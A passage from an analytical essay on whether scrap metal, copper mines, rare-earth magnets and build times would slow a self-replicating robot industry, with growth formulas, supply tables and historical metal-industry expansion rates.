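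| Metal | Stock per person in a rich country, in robots' worth | From ore, GJ per tonne | From scrap, GJ per tonne | Share of the illustrative case that scrap could supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 24 | 19 | 4 | 90% |
| Aluminium | 6 | 86 | 6 | 70% |
| Copper | 4 | 53 | 10 | 100% |

Scrap could supply about 556 of the 643 kg per robot, or 86% by mass, but almost none of the silicon or magnets. Using scrap would cut the electricity needed for the loop's materials by 46%, from a steady 326 MW to about 177 MW, and the heat and fuel by 70%. Furnaces for scrap are also simpler than refineries for ore. A steelworks that only melts scrap takes perhaps two years to build today, and a small aluminium remelting shop can open within months.

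#### Copper in steel

Copper is the main obstacle to making good steel from scrap. Blowing oxygen through the melt burns out carbon but not copper, because iron combines with oxygen more readily than copper does. When the mill reheats the steel for rolling, the iron at the surface turns to scale and the copper stays behind. Copper melts at 1,085°C, which is below the usual rolling temperature, so it seeps between the grains and makes the surface crack.

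Mills therefore dilute scrap with iron made from ore. If that iron contains no copper, the largest share of scrap they can use is

scrap share = copper limit ÷ copper content of the scrap

A typical car contains about 23 kg of copper and 900 kg of steel. If a tenth of the copper stays with the steel after shredding, the scrap is about 0.25% copper. Sheet for car bodies can contain only about 0.06%, so scrap can make up about 24% of the sheet. Beams and reinforcing bars can contain 0.3 to 0.4%, so they can be made entirely from scrap, and frames, posts and buildings account for most of the steel in the illustrative case.

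Better sorting would raise the share. If robots cut out the wiring and motors before shredding and left only 3% of the copper, the scrap would be under 0.08% copper, nearly clean enough for car bodies. People in low-wage countries already pick copper out of shredded steel by hand, so sorting scrap is one of the more plausible jobs for early robots.

#### Mixed aluminium and clean copper

Aluminium reacts with oxygen more readily than almost all the elements mixed into it, so trying to burn off iron, copper or silicon in a furnace would burn the aluminium first. Casting alloys contain 7 to 12% silicon, while the alloys that factories press into window or solar-panel frames usually contain about 1% or less. Melting the two together gives metal fit mainly for castings. Joint housings and machine parts can be castings, but panel frames need sorted scrap or new aluminium to dilute the mixture.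 The assumed 70% allows for that. Thin scrap such as foil also loses several per cent of its metal to oxidation in the furnace.

Copper is the easiest metal to recycle fully. A factory can melt clean wire and draw it again. Dirtier scrap can go through a smelter and then the same electrolytic refining as new copper, and it comes out just as pure. During refining, nickel and iron stay dissolved in the acid, while silver and gold fall to the bottom of the tank.

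#### Scattered magnets

Magnets are hard to recycle because most products contain so little of them. A computer hard drive has perhaps 15 grams and an electric car's motor about 2 kg. Recovering the 3,000 tonnes in the illustrative case would take 200 million hard drives or 1.5 million car motors. A 5-megawatt wind turbine without a gearbox contains about 3 tonnes, enough for a thousand robots. A thousand such turbines would supply the loop for a year, but nearly all turbines of this type are still running.

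Most recycled rare earths come from cuttings at magnet factories, which are mainly in China. The IEA projects that by 2030 Europe will generate half of the world's magnet scrap from wind turbines and a quarter of the scrap from electric cars. Recycling could reduce the need for newly mined magnet metals by up to 35% by 2050, which is too late for a robot industry starting now.

Silicon scrap is not a better source either. Factories already remelt their offcuts, and most solar panels are too new to have been thrown away. Old cells also contain silver and other impurities that make them unsuitable for growing new crystals.

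#### Scrap and growth

Today's scrap comes from products that people bought decades ago, when the world used less metal. Refineries make around 5 million tonnes of copper a year from scrap. A self-replicating robot industry would need 1% of that copper at one million robots a year and 10% at ten million, a little over three doublings later.

Most of that scrap already has a buyer. If the loop outbids a cable maker for old wire, the cable maker has to buy newly mined copper instead. Scrap saves the loop time and energy, but it adds to the total supply only when it would otherwise have gone to landfill or stayed in abandoned cables. Many countries also tax or limit exports of steel scrap. From May 2027, companies in the European Union will be able to export scrap classed as waste outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, only to destinations the EU has approved.

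### The argument over dependence

Sceptics say that a group without mines depends on governments that can refuse to sell. The usual reply is that a young robot industry needs small amounts of ordinary materials, which it can buy early and store. For a group outside China, those amounts need to be small compared with output outside China rather than world output, because China could refuse to sell. The table uses China's 2024 share for magnets and its 2025 shares for the other materials. The silicon share is rough, and the volumes are for solid material.

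| Material | Needed for one million robots, tonnes | Share of output outside China | Volume, cubic metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 500,000 | 0.05% | 64,000 |
| Aluminium | 80,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| Copper | 50,000 | 0.3% | 5,600 |
| Solar-grade silicon | 10,000 | 10% | 4,300 |
| Magnets | 3,000 | 17% | 400 |
| Gallium | 6 | 67% | 1 |

A group could get steel, aluminium and copper by buying them or recycling scrap. No single state controls the supply, the metals can be stored for years, and every city has scrap. The group would lose access only if many governments refused together to supply it.

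Governments have refused to sell ordinary materials before. In October 1940 the United States stopped selling iron and steel scrap to Japan, which had bought most of its imported scrap from the US. Governments would have a stronger motive to refuse if they believed, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, that a fast-growing robot industry could give its owner a decisive military advantage. The risk of a joint refusal would therefore grow as the robot industry succeeded.

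Buying solar-grade silicon could work at first. It keeps indefinitely in sealed bags, and a group could also buy finished panels or use another source of power. But at ten million robots a year, the industry would need about as much polysilicon as all the plants outside China produce, so it would need Chinese suppliers or its own plant.

The loop could manage without most of the gallium it would use, so a refusal by suppliers to sell it would be only a nuisance. Gallium still looks like the sceptics' best case, because the loop would need two-thirds of the new metal produced outside China. A year's supply for the loop would fill one cubic metre and cost about $9 million, even at $1,500 a kilogram.

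Stockpiling works less well for battery cells. One pack per robot would take only 2.3 gigawatt-hours a year, about 0.15% of the world's battery demand in 2025. However, cells slowly lose capacity in storage, and the suspended controls of October 2025 cover some of the materials used to make them. A group could store lithium chemicals instead, but it would then need its own cell factory.

Sceptics are right that a group without reliable access to Chinese magnets would struggle to stockpile enough to last until it could make its own. A newcomer would need about four to five years to build a working NdPr refinery. A robot industry that made one million robots in its first year and doubled output every year would use 45,000 tonnes of magnets in four years and 93,000 in five. Even 45,000 tonnes is two and a half times what all the magnet factories outside China make in a year. If output doubled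 every two years, the industry would need 22,000 tonnes over four years or 34,000 over five, still more than those factories make in a year. Storage is easy, since the first year's 3,000 tonnes would fit in a large garage and coated magnets keep for years if they stay dry.

Dysprosium is even harder to buy. Sixty tonnes a year is a tiny amount, but every shipment from China needs a licence, and officials base their decision partly on the declared use. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had warned foreign companies against stockpiling large amounts of rare earths. A group can build up a stockpile only if someone will sell it more than it needs now.

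## Calculating the effect on growth

A short formula calculates how much slow mines and refineries hold back a robot industry, based on their share of its equipment and how fast the rest could grow.

### A growth formula with build times

K is the total cost of all the working equipment in a loop, from robots to mines. If each unit of equipment makes r units of new equipment a year, the loop makes rK a year. If all the new equipment goes into growth and the loop grows at a constant rate g, it is exp(gL) times as large after L years and doubles every 0.693 ÷ g years.

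Now suppose that a share s of the new equipment takes L years to build. To keep pace with the rest, the loop must bring g × s × K of this kind into service each year. But whatever enters service L years from now needs paying for today, and by then the loop will be exp(gL) times larger. So today's spending on this kind is g × s × exp(gL) × K. Adding up all the kinds gives the loop's total output, rK, and K cancels:

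r = g × sum of s × exp(gL)

If a loop doubles in size every year, a plant that takes three years to build is paid for when the loop is an eighth of the size it will be when the plant opens.

The formula assumes that the whole cost of a plant falls on the first day of building and that nothing wears out. It also assumes that the loop already has its kinds of equipment in the right proportions. The first assumption is pessimistic, since builders pay for a mine over several years. If they pay evenly over the build time, and everything takes equally long to build, the formula becomes

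g = ln(1 + rL) ÷ L

American manufacturing has an r of about 0.5, because it holds two dollars of equipment for each dollar of yearly value added. An r of 1 would require AI to double the output of the same equipment, which is the low end of the gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect. The table gives doubling times in years for both values, calculated here from the two payment rules rather than taken from published estimates.

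| Build time | r = 1, paid at start | r = 0.5, paid at start | r = 1, paid evenly | r = 0.5, paid evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 year for everything | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 3 years for everything | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 years for everything | 4.0 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| 16 years for everything | 5.4 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 10 years for a tenth, 1 year for the rest | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
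| 4 years for a twentieth, 1 year for the rest | 1.4 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

Doubling times rise much more slowly than build times. Lengthening the build time from one year to sixteen multiplies the doubling time by about four, because a loop that grows more slowly loses less by committing output early. But a small share of equipment with very long build times slows growth a lot. When a tenth of the equipment takes ten years to build and r is 1, the loop has to devote 63% of its output to that tenth.

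Wear also slows growth. If a share w of the equipment wears out each year, the g in front of the sum becomes g + w. If a tenth wears out each year and build times are one year, the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 1.4 years for an r of 1, and from 2.0 to 2.5 years for an r of 0.5.

One year is a reasonable estimate of the build time for an ordinary factory. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research institute Epoch AI, finds that companies in China can build a robot or car factory in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, though they usually take ten to twelve. Elsewhere, a new factory typically takes two years or more.

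### How much of the equipment is slow

The last row of the table is closest to a plausible robot industry. At about $8,000 per tonne of yearly output, the copper mine in the illustrative case costs $400 for each robot made per year. At the American ratio, making one $30,000 robot per year takes about $60,000 of equipment, so the mine is under 1% of the total. Even if the mines and refineries for everything else cost ten times as much as the copper mine, all of them together would be only about 7%. The assumed 50 kg of copper per robot could be several times too low, which would raise the share, but probably not much above a tenth.

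A far more detailed calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives similar results. Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast a fully automated economy could copy itself. He finds that it would double in about a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to find the mix of industries that grows fastest when all output goes back into production.

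The technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a growth rate of 0.79 a year, or a doubling time of about 11 months, if plants run around the clock with normal downtime and there are no delays. If all buildings and other structures, which make up about half of all equipment by value, enter service two years after the spending, the rate falls to 0.49 and the doubling time rises to 1.4 years. With the same delay, the simple formula gives a doubling time of 1.5 years.

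This test is harsher than slowing only the mines, because it delays half the equipment rather than a twentieth. The delay corresponds to a construction time of about four years, since builders spend the money gradually and the average dollar is tied up for only half the construction period. Binder prefers a much shorter delay for structures, six months, which suits an automated factory but is too short for a deep mine.

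### The wrong number for L

S&P Global's average of 16 years from discovery to production is too long to use as L in the formula, because L starts when the loop pays for the equipment. In the copper figures behind such averages, construction takes only 2.4 years. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, compares the 15 to 20 years a major copper mine takes with the two years between generations of AI chips, but the mine figure includes years when the deposit lay untouched, and the chip figure leaves out the years of research behind each generation.

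If mines are 5% of the equipment, everything else has a lead time of one year, and r is 1, the loop doubles every 1.3 years when each mine takes three years and every 2.8 years when each takes sixteen.

Exploration, studies and permits can slow growth even though they cost much less than construction. If 5% of each mine's cost fell sixteen years before it opened and the rest three years before, the loop would still take 1.8 years to double. At that rate, the loop would have been more than 400 times smaller sixteen years earlier, so even modest spending on drilling for its future mines would have taken a large share of its output.

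In practice a loop can avoid most of this, because others have already done the early work on the world's known reserves. Those reserves hold 980 million tonnes of copper, enough for nearly 20 billion robots at the assumed 50 kg each. A loop that started at one million robots a year and doubled every 1.2 years would take about 16 years to use that much. It would have to share the copper with other users and buy or lease the deposits, but it would not need to discover new ones for most of that time. It can also apply for permits and plan many mines at once while its factories are still growing.

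Studies and permits therefore mostly delay the first mine. If they take four years, the loop has no metal of its own for four years plus construction time. Later mines can go through the same steps while earlier ones are under construction, so their delays overlap. However, if a government approves mines at a fixed rate, say one a year, regardless of demand, the number of mines grows linearly and the formula no longer applies.

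### Growing on bought copper and magnets

A loop that buys its metal can postpone its own mines and grow at the speed of its factories until its demand becomes too large for the market. The time this takes is

years = doubling time × log₂(robots a year at the limit ÷ robots a year at the start)

The table measures time from when the loop reaches one million robots a year. It uses doubling times of 1.2 and 2.0 years, the results for a one-year build time with r = 1 and r = 0.5 respectively. The limits follow from the assumed material per robot and the earlier comparisons with world output.

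| Limit | Robots a year | Doublings | Years at 1.2 per doubling | Years at 2.0 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All magnets made outside China | 5.9 million | 2.6 | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| 10% of the world's magnet metal (NdPr) | 10 million | 3.3 | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| 10% of the world's refined copper | 58 million | 5.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| All of the world's magnet metal | 100 million | 6.6 | 8.1 | 13.1 |
| All of the world's refined copper | 580 million | 9.2 | 11.2 | 18.1 |

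A tenth is a sensible limit for copper because demand on that scale would raise the price by roughly a third, and other buyers and their governments would notice. With that limit, the loop has seven to eleven years to open its own copper mines. That is enough time to build a mine on an already studied deposit, even at the speed of today's mining companies, if the permits are granted.

Magnets leave much less time. A newcomer needs four to five years to get NdPr separation working, but a fast loop would use up all the magnets made outside China about three years after reaching a million robots a year. A loop limited to those suppliers would have to start its refinery one or two years before reaching a million. It would probably have enough time to do so. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Reaching a million takes six doublings, or about seven years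 at 1.2 years each. Humanoid output has recently doubled every six months, which would shorten this to three years, but Denain and Rivière consider that pace unrepresentative because output is still tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

If the loop starts its refinery two years too late, its output stalls for two years. If it normally doubles every 1.2 years, it is then about a third of the size it would have reached, and this ratio stays the same after growth resumes.

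A loop that bought finished parts would face shortages even earlier. Current production of planetary and cycloidal reducers, the precision gearboxes between a robot's motors and its joints, is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to humanoids. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10 to 30 times by 2030, since making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking. A loop with its own machine tools could make reducers, but it would need ore and a refinery to produce neodymium.

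### The dispute over resource limits

When Davidson and Hadshar published their estimate, some readers objected that it ignored raw materials. One pointed out that a mine needs more than a decade to get from exploration to a finished feasibility study, then 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction. The same reader added that commodity prices boom and bust on this timescale. Another objection was that fast growth would raise interest rates and make it hard to finance mines that pay back slowly.

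The reply was that the estimate already includes resource costs, because it measures how long a dollar of equipment takes to produce a dollar of value, and some of that value could come from mining new metal. This is only partly right for Davidson and Hadshar's calculation, which leaves out mines and power plants. It is right for Binder's, which covers mining, power and construction as well as factories, and still gives about a year. Leaving out the cost of mines therefore changes the estimate little, but the formula needs a separate term for the time they take to build, and includes one.

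The formula also covers the objection about interest rates. Money that the loop puts into a mine could have gone into factories growing at the rate g, so the mine has to earn interest by a factor of exp(gL). At a growth rate of 0.5 per year, a mine that the loop pays for four years ahead effectively costs over seven times its price. When this applies to only a twentieth of the equipment, it adds weeks or months to the doubling time, as the last row of the first table shows.

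Another part of the reply was that a three-year build time does not force a three-year doubling time, because a loop that doubled every year could open eight times as many mines every three years. This is correct, but the loop would then have seven times as much mine capacity under construction as in operation. If mines were a twentieth of the equipment and everything else took a year to build, mines would account for 17% of the loop's spending. The loop would also need an r of 1.6, about three times the American figure.

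#### What cheap materials can hide

Binder argues that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. *The AI Industrial Explosion* tests this by raising the equipment needed per tonne in the industry that mines copper, nickel, lead and zinc. Multiplying it by 20 lowers the growth rate only from 0.788 to 0.751 a year, which lengthens the doubling time by about two weeks. Copper is unlikely to need such a large increase soon. Doubling the total amount of copper ever mined would lower the grade of the poorest ore in use to about 0.37% and raise the equipment needed per tonne by a factor of about 1.4.

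This argument is convincing about cost but weaker about supply, because a missing material can stop production even if it is cheap, as carmakers short of magnets found in 2025. The input-output tables group many materials together, so dysprosium and neodymium would be counted within a much larger industry. In discussing whether chips could be the bottleneck, *The AI Industrial Explosion* concedes that it could be missing a bottleneck hidden within a larger sector. Its answer for chips is that a slow sector can make up for its lead time by producing more. That works for rare earths only if the loop starts building early enough.

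The calculation also describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Consumer goods and services make up too much of today's economy, and machinery and metals too little. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the present American economy and finds that energy production could not double within two years of full automation, even if the economy reinvested everything it could. The first doubling would take about four years and the second about half as long. A small loop can avoid much of this slow start by buying metal and power from the rest of the world, but a whole country trying to grow at the same rate would first have to build the mines, mills and power stations.

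#### The copper in the ground

Other advocates of fast growth argue that the Earth contains enough copper. Enough solar panels to raise the world's energy use a hundredfold might need about 20 billion tonnes, at 5.5 tonnes per megawatt. That is more than three times the estimate in *The AI Industrial Explosion* of five to six billion tonnes for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones. But the continental crust contains about 130 trillion tonnes of copper, and 0.015% of that would be enough.

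The total copper in the crust overstates how much a loop could practically use. The crust averages around 0.006% copper, about an eightieth of the roughly 0.5% in today's ore. Below roughly 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock instead of forming separate copper minerals, so flotation cannot extract them. Miners would have to break down the rock chemically, which might raise the energy per tonne by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A loop would switch to aluminium wiring long before it had to mine such rock.

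The amount of copper in the ground also does not determine how fast it can be mined. At the 2025 rate of 23 million tonnes a year, mining 20 billion tonnes would take about 870 years. If the world's copper mines doubled their output every 1.2 years, they would use up five to six billion tonnes in about nine years. Copper in the ground could therefore limit a very large and fast-growing industry, but it does not limit the first few doublings.

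#### Resource limits in the past

Davidson and Hadshar also point out that resource shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found new deposits, used less or switched to something else. The best-known example is a bet that the economist Julian Simon made with the biologist Paul Ehrlich in 1980. Simon bet that the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals, including copper, would not rise over ten years. All five fell, so Ehrlich paid Simon.

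This record comes from a period of slow growth. Copper mines produced about half a million tonnes in 1900 and 23 million in 2025, so output grew about 3% a year and doubled about every 23 years. *Photons = Tokens* uses an International Energy Agency forecast that copper demand will rise from 28 million tonnes in 2025 to 42 million in 2040, which implies slightly slower growth. If a mine takes 16 years to open, demand growing at that pace doubles less than once in the meantime, while a loop that doubles every 1.2 years would double about 13 times. Past success at avoiding shortages is good evidence that substitutes and new deposits exist, but weak evidence that they would arrive in time for such a loop.

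### The fastest expansions of metal industries

Better evidence comes from countries that expanded a metal industry quickly. The table gives average doubling times over the period shown. The output figures are approximate.

| Industry | Period | Output at start and end, tonnes a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium, United States | 1939–1943 | 3,000 to 167,000 | 0.7 years |
| New aluminium, United States | 1939–1943 | 150,000 to 835,000 | 1.6 years |
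| Polysilicon, China | 2020–2023 | 400,000 to 1.5 million | 1.6 years |
| Mined nickel, Indonesia | 2016–2023 | 200,000 to 2 million | 2.1 years |
| Steel, China | 2000–2007 | 130 million to 490 million | 3.7 years |
| Mined copper, DR Congo | 2016–2024 | 850,000 to 3.3 million | 4.1 years |
| Mined copper, Chile | 1990–2000 | 1.6 million to 4.6 million | 6.6 years |

On several occasions, refining has doubled in under two years, as fast as a loop with an r of 0.5 would need. Copper mining has been much slower. Indonesia's nickel figure is unusually favorable because a ban on ore exports had cut its output before 2016, and because its ore lies near the surface, where miners can dig it up without building a flotation mill.

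Of these countries, only the United States, during the war, was trying to grow as fast as physically possible. Chile and the DR Congo grew as fast as prices, investors and the demand for copper allowed, so their doubling times are upper limits on what mining requires. How much a determined state could shorten them is unknown, because no country seems to have made a wartime effort to mine copper on a large scale. However, the table contains only the fastest cases, and each country had rich deposits and could buy trucks, mills and chemicals from a much larger world economy. A closed loop would have to make those goods itself.

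The wartime weapons programmes grew faster still. According to Denain and Rivière, American tank production multiplied by about 4.5 a year during the Second World War and synthetic rubber production by about 4.7, doubling every five to six months. But American steel output rose by only about a third between 1940 and 1944. Tank makers used steel that would have gone into cars and other civilian products, so they did not have to wait for new mines. Synthetic rubber, which the country had hardly made before, took four years to become a large industry despite government funding.

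Like the tank makers, a young robot industry would take a small share of metal that others already produce. If mines could double their copper output only every four years, as the Congolese record suggests, an industry doubling every 1.2 years would outgrow its own mines soon after it stopped buying copper. If it had been buying 10% of the world's present output, it would be making 58 million robots a year by then. Making ten times as many, about the number that all of today's refined copper would allow, would require 3.3 more doublings. Those would take about four years at the speed of its factories and about thirteen at the speed of Congolese mining.
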